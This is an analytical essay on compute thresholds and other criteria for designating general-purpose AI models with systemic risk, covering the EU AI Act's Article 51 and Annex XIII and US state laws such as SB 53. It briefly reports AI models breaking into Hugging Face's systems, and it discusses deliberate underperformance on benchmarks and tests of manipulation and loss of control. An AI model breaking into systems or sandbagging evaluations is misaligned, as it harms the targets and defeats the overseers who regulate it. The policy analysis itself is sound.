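The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it to be accurate within 30%. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives a range of about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, entirely above the threshold. The margin matters only for models close to the threshold. For example, a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. The compute used in the largest training runs is growing fourfold a year, so 30% is only about ten weeks of growth. Heim and Koessler conclude that the exact method of counting is not critical.

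### Models that someone else modifies

Companies often take an existing model and train it further. If all of them had the duties of a developer, thousands of small firms would have to comply. The European Commission therefore treats a company as the developer of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

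A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt the model without becoming responsible for it under these rules. If it used 1.5 × 10^25, the Commission would presume that the modified model had high-impact capabilities, and the company would take on the duties for systemic risk. When a company can't find out or estimate the original compute of a designated model, the limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. This is usually stricter than a limit based on the true figure, because nearly all designated models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

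The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. That limit is also high compared with a figure from research that Pistillo and Villalobos use, in which fine-tuning improved a model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it took 14.4% of the original compute. But they wanted to know when fine-tuning should count towards a model's total compute, while the Commission's rule determines who is responsible for the modified model.

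Both rules can fail to cover a model when two companies divide the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would put a single company above the threshold. But neither company would normally have to notify the Commission, because the first stayed below 10^25 and the second added only 22% to the first company's compute.

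The rules are stricter for versions a company makes of its own model. The Commission treats everything the company develops from the same pre-training run as one model, both before and after release, so the company can't stay below the threshold by dividing later training among several versions.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold only to show the regulator which models might cause large-scale harm and to make their developers spend enough on understanding the risks. Compute suits this purpose because developers can calculate it cheaply and early, outsiders can check it, and developers can't easily avoid the threshold without making the model worse.

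They think the final safeguards should depend on tests of what the model can do, much as doctors use a cheap screening test to choose which patients to examine thoroughly and then base treatment on the examination.

They consider the Act largely consistent with this division, and on the whole they are right. The developer of a model above the threshold must evaluate it and assess and reduce its risks, but the threshold does not determine which safeguards are needed. A model that does badly on tests of dangerous abilities should need fewer safeguards.

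The Act fits less well with their condition that precautions should be easy to remove. A developer whose tests show little danger must still meet all the evaluation, reporting and security duties, unless it persuades the Commission that the model doesn't belong among the most advanced. The filter therefore does more than select models for examination, since a model that passes usually stays in the category. This does little harm if the duties are light for low-risk models, which depends on how strictly the Commission enforces them.

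Besides risk estimates and capability tests, Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which adjusts raw training compute for improvements in training methods but is harder to measure. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users, to catch modestly capable but very widely used models.

### Legal loopholes

The argument that training compute is hard to avoid holds only while the training method stays the same. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that let a developer reach the same capabilities with less training compute, or improve a model without passing a threshold. They propose correcting the compute count for each technique.

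Fine-tuning is the easiest gap to close. It was unclear whether fine-tuning counted under the American order, and one proposal was to include it whenever it exceeded 15% of the original compute. The EU already counts a developer's own fine-tuning, so the gap remains only when a different company does the fine-tuning.

Reusing an existing model is harder to account for. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an older one and needs much less training to reach a similar standard. Kickstarting and reincarnation, two related reinforcement learning techniques, let a new system start from what an older one has learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and want regulators to adjust for the saving. With the full tenfold correction, a distilled model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10^25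 FLOP and exceed the threshold.

The Commission's later guidelines instead exclude the compute used to train the older model. Counting it in full would be too harsh, because a small model that imitates one trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the threshold however limited its abilities. But excluding it entirely leaves distillation as a simple way to stay below the threshold. Some compute still counts under the rule on private synthetic data, though usually far less than the original training took.

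In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and then continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The Commission counts the compute used to train the smaller model, but the total can still be lower than it would be from scratch. A model that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might take 1.6 × 10^25 with a 20% saving, still above the threshold, or 4.8 × 10^24 with a 76% saving, less than half of it.

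A developer can also move compute from training to inference, when the finished model answers questions, for example by letting the model work through a problem at length or try many solutions and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. They think even more training compute could be replaced in mathematics and programming.

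They recommend that regulators include inference compute, but this would make the threshold much less useful. A developer knows its training compute in advance, while inference compute depends on how much each customer will pay for an answer. The high cost per answer offers some protection, since few people would pay a thousand times the normal price, but a well-funded attacker might need only a few answers.

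The estimates are also rough. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. A correction of "up to ten times", or of somewhere between 20% and 76%, would give regulators and companies something new to dispute, when the main advantage of a single number is that both sides can agree whether a model exceeds it.

Whether these techniques are loopholes depends partly on the developer's reasons for using them. Heim and Koessler regard better training methods as gradual technical progress, separate from attempts to get around the rule. Developers use distillation mainly to save money, and many will end up below the threshold without intending to avoid it. Either way, the regulator gets no advance notice of a capable model. The Commission can still designate such a model under Annex XIII, but it must decide case by case, probably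 after the model's abilities have become apparent.

### Models that never leave the company

A compute threshold can be applied early, but the duties it triggers may start later if a company uses the model only internally. The Act applies to models placed on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

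Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that it may. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside it. The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš points out that, in OpenAI's own account, a model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

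The Commission's documents support Andrš's reading for models that a company uses in its operations. Under the guidelines, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it offers others. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential in this way and do not affect people's rights, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, does not extend this exemption to models with systemic risk. Huijts's reading fits a research model that the company is only testing.

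A model that staff use to write a commercial product's code would probably fall under the Act, while an experimental model in a test environment probably would not. The Act is weakest during testing, when developers know least about what a new model can do. A lower compute threshold would not help, because the problem is when the duties begin.

### The threshold three years later

Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP on the list that Epoch AI, a research institute, maintained at the end of 2024. The number must have grown since, because developers have continued to train larger models.

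Any such count is approximate, since many companies do not publish their compute. By July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The count also differs from the number of models with duties under the Act, because some are not on the EU market. Companies that released models before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

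The threshold has not changed. In 2026 the Council and the Parliament amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's online text of Article 51, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives the figure as 10^25, with no change marked. The Commission can also adjust the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but it does not appear to have done so as of December 2026.

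The legislators told the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and gave better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. The threshold might need to fall as better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, or rise as more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper and brings smaller companies above it. Heim and Koessler add that regulators should raise the threshold if they learn that the models it covers pose little risk.

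The definition of high-impact capabilities is a reason to raise the threshold, because it refers to the "most advanced" models and the European Commission expects that standard to rise over time. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, a developer that used 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would use 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP three years later. A model just above the threshold would then have used less than 2% as much compute as the largest models, and the presumption that it matches their capabilities would be hard to defend.

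Raising the threshold to 6.4 × 10^26 would exempt most of the models it now covers, including some that could still do serious harm. Keeping it at 10^25 avoids this, but creates more paperwork and means more developers will contest the presumption with good reason. As long as the Commission handles those cases quickly, the lower threshold is the safer choice for a first filter.

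## Annex XIII, the EU's list of further criteria

The seven criteria in Annex XIII let the Commission designate a model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the capabilities test, or of learning that one will. It sets no such duty for models that might qualify only under Annex XIII, so the Commission must start the process, either by finding these models itself or after an alert from its scientific panel.

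| Criterion | Natural unit | Value in the Act | What it can add to training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Count | None | Whether the model runs on ordinary hardware |
| Quality or size of the data set | Tokens for size, no accepted unit for quality | None | What the model had a chance to learn |
| Training compute, or its cost, time or energy | FLOP, euros, days, kilowatt-hours | None in the Annex, 10^25 FLOP in Article 51 | An estimate when the developer publishes no figure |
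| Modalities | List of input and output types | None | Which kinds of harm to look for |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and tools | Test scores, length of task | None | What the model can do |
| Market reach | Registered business users in the Union | 10,000 | How many firms have access |
| Registered end users | People | None | How many people it may influence |

### Parameters, data and compute

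Anyone can count the parameters of a published model. The count mostly duplicates the information in training compute, but a regulator can use it to check the compute a developer reports. If a company reports 10^24 FLOP for a dense model with 400 billion parameters, the usual formula (compute is about six times parameters times tokens) implies that it trained the model on only about 400 billion tokens. Meta used 15.6 trillion for a model of that size.

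The number of parameters also indicates where a model can run. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card, while 400 billion take up 800 gigabytes and need a cluster of specialised chips. A criminal could run the smaller model at home, where the developer can't see what it does, so a low parameter count can be as worrying as a high one.

The data set criterion covers quality "or" size, although the two often move in opposite directions. A developer that filters 20 trillion tokens of web text down to the best 5 trillion has a smaller data set and probably a better model. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, point out that capability can depend heavily on data quality, which a FLOP count does not capture. The data's subject matter may be even more informative,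 since two models trained with the same compute could differ greatly in how much they learned about pathogens or breaking into computers.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may struggle to get this information. Developers have to publish a summary of their training content, but on 29 August 2026 the Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed one, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

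Training compute is on the list too, although the Act already has a cut-off for it. This lets the Commission consider a model just below the cut-off, or one whose training two companies divided between them. When it has no FLOP figure, the Commission can also use training cost, time or energy, but each must be converted into operations. On the Commission's assumptions, training Llama 3.1 405B would take about 21 million hours on H100 chips, which at 700 watts each is about 15 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. Older A100 chips would perform little more than half as many operations with the same electricity. A regulator that knows only the energy used could therefore be wrong about compute by nearly a factor of two. Cost is also an unreliable measure because the price of computing keeps falling.

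### Modalities and tests

The modalities criterion matters because the legislators probably set the compute cut-off with leading language models in mind. An image or speech model can be among the best of its kind with far less training compute, so it will often fall below the cut-off. A regulator can use the list of a model's inputs and outputs to decide which harms to look for. For example, a fraudster might use a model that produces speech to imitate a relative's voice, which a text-only model can't do. But the number of modalities doesn't show how well the model handles any of them, so this criterion is useful mainly for choosing which tests to run.

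Benchmarks and evaluations are the only criterion that measures capability directly. Results are given as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, or the length of the tasks it can complete unaided. The criterion includes autonomy and access to tools, so the Commission would have to decide whether to test the model alone or with the tools that customers connect to it. A model may fail a task on its own but complete it easily with a web browser.

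According to the European Commission's text of Recital 111, in the preamble, thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Training compute, which even Heim and Koessler call a very crude proxy, would have trouble meeting that standard.

### Business users and end users

Market reach is the only criterion in the Annex with a numerical threshold. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users based in the EU have access to it.

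This presumption has less effect than the one for compute, which puts a model in the systemic-risk category unless its developer rebuts it. A model with 10,000 business users meets one of the seven criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it.

The wording also refers to access, so a firm that registered once and never used the model would seem to count. Every firm counts the same, whether it is a hospital group or a designer working alone. Ten thousand business users could mean ten thousand people using the model at work or, if the firms have built it into their products, many millions of customers.

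Even so, this is the closest the Annex comes to the bank indicators for substitutability. It tells a regulator that many firms may depend on a model, which the model's compute and test scores would not show. The regulator would learn more if it also knew how quickly those firms could switch to another model.

The Annex sets no threshold for registered end users, unlike the Digital Services Act, which sets one at 45 million users. Counting only registered users leaves out people who use a chatbot without an account and those who download a model and run it privately.

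### A list in place of a formula

Unlike the Basel method, Annex XIII has no weights, no formula and no common scale. The preamble provides only for an "overall assessment" of the criteria.

One advantage of the list is that a single severe finding can be enough to designate a model. If a regulator instead averaged scores from 0 to 100 on each criterion, a model that scored 100 on tests of dangerous capabilities and 5 on the other six criteria would average about 19. It would rank below an unremarkable model that scored 30 on everything. An official using the list can designate the first model and leave the second alone. Averaging also weakens the Basel score, since a dominant custodian can't reach the cut-off through substitutability alone.

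The list can also work without a scoring formula because the Commission will probably apply it to few models. It needs Annex XIII only for models that the compute presumption misses or that it has a special reason to examine, whereas bank supervisors score about 80 banks every year, which would be slow and contentious without a formula. The Commission also doesn't have to decide how many users should count as much as one point on a biology test, a question for which there is little evidence.

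The drawback is that a developer can't work out the result in advance. A bank can calculate how selling Level 3 assets will change its score, but a developer with 9,000 business users and good benchmark results can only guess whether its model will be designated. Because there is no set calculation, two teams of officials with the same facts might reach different decisions, and an outsider couldn't reproduce either one.

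The criteria also overlap. Training compute depends mostly on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so the first three criteria are close to one criterion counted three times. An official who reports that a model "meets four of the seven criteria" may have shown only that the model is large and popular. The indicators in the Basel score also overlap on size, but researchers could measure how much because the weights and data were public.

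A developer who disagrees with the decision can ask for a reassessment under Article 52, but it must wait at least six months and give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. That is a long wait for a product the developer may replace within a year. If the developer thinks the Commission weighed the old facts wrongly, it would have to go to court.

Annex XIII is there to catch models that the main test misses, and for that purpose its flexibility is probably worth the uncertainty, so long as the Commission publishes its reasons. The list would be a poor main test, because every developer would be waiting for an individual decision. The Commission can make the list more like a formula without new legislation, since Article 52 lets it specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

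### How to measure reach

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released six studies by outside experts on the rules for general-purpose models. Three of them propose ways to measure items on the Annex XIII list, namely reach, capabilities and safety. The studies represent their authors' opinions and do not bind the Commission. The computer scientist Joaquin Vanschoren worked on all three, so their agreement that the three measures belong together is not fully independent.

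In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), Röttger, Hovy and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it inputs to which it responds. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. They argue that counting people exposed only indirectly would put every internet user within reach of every major model and make the measure useless.

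They would have companies report three numbers for each model every month:

- registered users who sent more than N requests through an app or website
- unique internet addresses that did the same without an account
- customers who made more than N requests through an API, the connection that lets other software use a model

N is still to be decided. They want it above one, so that a person who tries a model once doesn't count, but low enough to include casual users.

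The number of API customers alone would be far too low, because one customer may run an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues therefore place the reporting duty on whoever offers the model to users, even if another company developed it. Suppose a developer has 2 million users in its own chat app and 5,000 API customers, and 20 of those customers run apps with 3 million users between them. The API count is 5,000, but the combined total is about 5 million. That total includes the 20 app companies as well as their users, and it counts twice anyone who uses two of the apps. Röttger and colleagues expect such double counting to be negligible. That is doubtful for people who use the same model at work and at home, but the error matters much less than missing 3 million people.

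They also considered and rejected alternatives to relying on companies' reports. Download counts, online searches and news coverage show how popular a model is, but not how many Europeans use it in a given month, and some of these measures are easy to fake. Surveys fail because most people who use ChatGPT don't know which version of which model they are using.

Röttger and colleagues propose two cut-offs based on the number of users. Companies below the first would not have to report. They expect this cut-off to be in the thousands, which would leave hundreds of companies reporting. The second would mark the point at which a model's reach becomes relevant to systemic risk, and they suggest it might be in the millions. They leave both figures open because there is hardly any public data on how many people in the EU use each model. They propose starting to collect reports several months before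 setting the cut-offs.

The Annex counts firms with access to a model and sets its threshold at 10,000, while the study counts people who use the model, and its threshold would probably start in the millions. A model sold only to companies could therefore easily meet the Annex's threshold without coming near the study's. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports.

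The risks they have in mind come mainly from bias. A chatbot influences what its users read and how a subject is framed for them. The effect on any one person may be tiny, but it adds up if millions of people use the same model. Their examples, none of which requires a leading model, are a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, one that favours American cultural norms, and one that gives misleading answers about climate change.

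They consider such harms less severe than the catastrophes people fear from the most capable models, but "almost certainly materialising right now", and expect them to come more from ordinary use than from criminals. The mechanism is plausible, but the study does not measure how far any model has shifted public opinion, so "almost certainly" is stronger than its evidence supports.

Designation might not do much about these harms either. Röttger and colleagues compared them with the third draft of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The draft's four main risks all come from advanced capabilities, and it treats discrimination and harm to democratic processes as secondary. Some duties, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, have little to do with bias, but others are general enough to cover it. For example, a developer could add bias tests to the risk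 report it has to write.

They list three difficulties with using reach: it would bring in weaker models and might draw attention away from the most dangerous ones, rules about bias are politically contentious, and the regulator would need a second kind of expertise. They don't weigh these against the benefits. They think using reach is legally feasible, and the preamble and the Annex support this view. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the developer of a popular but ordinary model would have a serious argument against designation.

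The study also leaves out reach of the kind that makes a custody bank important. Röttger and colleagues mention models used in hospitals, infrastructure and finance, but set them aside because the risk there depends on where people use a model, not on how many use it. A model with 50,000 users who run power grids would score very low on their measure.

### A score for capabilities

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a method much more like the Basel score. They would run each model on a set of benchmarks, combine the results with fixed weights and compare the total with the score of a reference model.

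The suggested set has six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge with ten answers to choose from. GPQA Diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems in a mathematics collection, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. The last two benchmarks test how well models work as agents, repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) and doing machine-learning engineering (MLE-bench). To limit the cost, the developer would run only part of each. A benchmark should be widely accepted and publicly available, cost no more than about $1,000 to run, and add something the others lack. It should be removed from the set once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

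For their worked example, they ran 33 models on the first four benchmarks. They standardised each benchmark by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which is the correction that Benoit and colleagues wanted for the bank score. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of results that best separates the models. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

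score = 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH Level 5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

They used the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.99, as an arbitrary cut-off. (The rounded weights shown here give 0.98.) Nine of the 33 models reach the cut-off. The table shows a selection.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79% | 66% | 95% | 97% | 3.11 |
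| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 56% | 57% | 94% | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71% | 45% | 60% | 82% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (cut-off) | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 42% | 56% | 87% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8% | 39% | 73% | 15% | −1.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 7% | 27% | 23% | −2.66 |

The score and the compute cut-off give different results for some of these models. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times 10^25 FLOP to train but scores below GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 72B passes on the score but was probably below the compute cut-off. By the usual formula, a model of its size would exceed 10^25 FLOP only after training on more than 23 trillion tokens, about 50% more than Meta used for the much larger Llama model. If the law is meant to identify models with high-impact capabilities, the test score is better evidence than compute in both cases.

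Tests can easily go wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranks 31st of 33 in the table because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. A regulator that relied on these figures would have exempted it. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed as solving 73% of the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview, which is hardly believable. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with known failures, and filled some gaps in the data with statistical estimates.

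The weights matter less than one might expect from the method. Once adjusted for scale, each benchmark has between 23% and 26% of the weight, so the result is close to a plain average, which Hobbhahn and colleagues offer as a simpler alternative. When they dropped one benchmark at a time, the ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.93. Busch and colleagues found something similar for banks.

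The choice of reference model matters far more, since two models would pass instead of nine if o1-preview were the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator, and by July 2025 they already thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic than GPT-4o. Small score differences also matter near the cut-off. Mistral Large misses by 0.05 points and would have passed with four more correct answers among GPQA Diamond's 198 questions.

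They propose testing in three steps to avoid the expense of running every test on weak models. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and any that scored below 40% on the first and below 45% on the second would stop there. Only the rest would take the remaining tests. The percentages are illustrative.

A developer might score badly on the benchmarks on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, and if the regulator got a much better result with the same methods, the regulator's score would replace the developer's. They also rely on reputation, since customers look at these benchmarks and a poor score hurts business. This incentive works for a company that sells its best model to the public, but less well for one that could show its customers other results.

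They want the regulator to revise the benchmarks, cut-off and instructions every six months, because they suspected that the best models were already close to the maximum score on HumanEval by May 2025. As the cut-off rises, older models drop out of the category. Hacker and colleagues object to the same effect in the legal definition.

The method also has limits. The single score captures 69% of the variation in results between models, and a model's unusual strength in one field may be in the remaining 31%. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that they haven't fully shown how to interpret the score, and that its value depends on which benchmarks and models go into it. They don't claim that it measures systemic risk; it indicates only whether a model is among the most capable.

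### Safety benchmarks

Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model may be very capable without being very dangerous, and that a less capable model may still help someone plan a cyberattack. He would therefore add tests of harmful behaviour and base designation on both these and capability results, though he doesn't settle whether either would be enough alone.

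The tests would cover the Code of Practice's four main risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests fairly mature and the tests for manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, a manipulation test, one AI model tries to persuade another to hand over money, but success at this may not predict success with people. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, covers twelve kinds of hazard and keeps some of its prompts secret so that developers can't prepare for them. Many models failed it more than 10% of the time.

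To limit costs, he proposes two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take cheap capability tests and some efficient checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model would go on to the full safety tests if it did well on the capability tests, raised concerns on the checks or was meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis.

This undercuts his argument that safety tests would catch dangerous models of middling ability. A model that is middling overall but strong in biology would leave the process after the first tier, because that tier has no test for weapons or cyberattacks. A short biology and cybersecurity check for every model would close the gap at some extra cost.

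Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations. Many cover one narrow behaviour, and many use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Existing tests focus more on offensive or biased content than on the misuse that worries the EU. Fixed tests also go out of date and miss problems that human experts find when they deliberately attack a model. He concludes that "a simple numerical score will not suffice" for a complete picture of a model's risk.

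His conclusion favours the Annex's list over a formula, at least for safety. It doesn't rule out using a number to decide which models deserve a closer look, and he uses capability scores that way himself.

### Whether anyone has used the list

No designation through Annex XIII is publicly known as of December 2026. The Commission could not investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026, and its formal requests of 29 August concerned safety, security and copyright. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually become public.

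The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, mentioned drawing on the panel's recommendations. Neither those recommendations nor any statement from the panel about the Annex XIII criteria appears to be public.

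Individual assessments also need staff. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. If it does, it will have little time to look for less capable models that qualify through their reach.

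## US state laws that pair compute with money

Annex XIII lets the European Commission designate models that fall below the compute threshold. US state lawmakers, by contrast, began with training compute alone and later added a financial threshold to reduce the number of developers subject to the full duties.

### From one number to two

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos note that this threshold applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. The order also set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

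California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An earlier draft would also have covered models expected to match the benchmark performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped this capability test and required both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the cost condition as a response to critics who expected cheaper computing to bring ever smaller developers above 10^26 FLOP. At the optimistic 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost condition was already stricter than the compute condition. If the price halved, the same money would buy 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute needed for coverage would therefore rise as prices fell, without any action by legislators.

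The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, pointed out that developers near the $100 million threshold would have to know the market price of compute. He still defended the condition because a company that spends more than that on compute can hardly claim to be too small to comply.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, asking in his veto message whether regulators should look at the cost and number of computations or at a system's actual risks. A year later California enacted SB 53, which kept the earlier bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the cost of training with the developer's revenue. According to a 2025 California Assembly analysis, a committee had added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups. A later Assembly analysis listed the threshold as $500 million, the figure in the enacted law.

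New York made the same change more quickly. Its RAISE Act, as signed on 19 December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from them, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Legislators had already agreed to replace the cost thresholds with California's revenue condition, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

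Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it differs from the other two states' laws mainly by requiring a yearly independent audit of large developers.

| Rule | Compute test | Money condition |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with a lower threshold for biological-sequence models | None |
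| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations, or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 | Compute cost above $100 million, or above $10 million for the fine-tuning |
| New York RAISE Act as first signed (2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or distillation from such a model | Compute cost of the original model above $100 million |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | For the heavier duties, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates |
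| New York RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

The three state laws now share almost identical definitions, which require developers to count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definitions do not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts if the data is not public. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and 5 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic training data, the EU total is 1.1 × 10^26. In California, the model exceeds 10^26 only if officials read "training" to include generating that data.

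The three state laws also have no equivalent of the order's lower threshold for biology models. They apply only to models trained on a broad data set and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a specialised biology model would probably fall outside them even if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

### Requiring both conditions

A developer has the full duties under the state laws only if

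training compute > 10^26 operations **and** revenue > $500 million

Four invented companies illustrate how much depends on the word "and".

| Company | Compute of its largest model | Revenue last year | Both conditions hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 4 × 10^26 | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| New laboratory | 4 × 10^26 | None | No | Yes |
| Retail chain with its own small model | 10^23 | $50 billion | No | Yes |
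| Start-up with an efficient model | 5 × 10^25 | $50 million | No | No |

Nobody proposes revenue as a sufficient condition, because it would cover a retail chain with enormous revenue and a tiny model. An average of several indicators could have the same problem, since the chain's revenue could offset its tiny model. Annex XIII can let a single criterion decide and still avoid this, because officials judge each case.

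Requiring both conditions can only shrink the group, since every developer that meets both also meets the compute test. Suppose compute identifies seven out of ten dangerous models, and two of the seven belong to developers with little revenue. The combined rule then identifies five. It also exempts some harmless models, but it still misses the three that compute missed, such as a model from the efficient start-up. If the main worry is that compute overlooks dangerous models, adding a revenue condition makes the problem worse.

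When the draft of SB 53 still had a $100 million revenue threshold, only OpenAI and xAI were known to meet both that and the compute threshold, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. After the law passed, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

### What revenue measures

Legislators explained their use of revenue in the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is a rough measure of whether a company can pay for lawyers, testers and reports. It is only indirectly related to harm, through the number of users, which is probably large when sales are high. A developer that gives its model away may have just as many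 users and earn nothing from them.

The $500 million figure also covers the whole company's revenue, and *More on SB 53*, an essay on the bill, objects that it is not specific to AI. A carmaker with one large model would have all the duties of a leading AI laboratory, while a laboratory that earned $450 million from AI alone would not.

Small developers probably did not need the exemption. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that a high compute threshold already exempts them, because the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, which supports adding some money condition, though not necessarily one based on revenue.

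The duties are also fairly light. A large developer has to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on its risk assessments. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual sales for the smallest company above the revenue threshold. Lighter duties weaken the case for an exemption because developers gain less from it.

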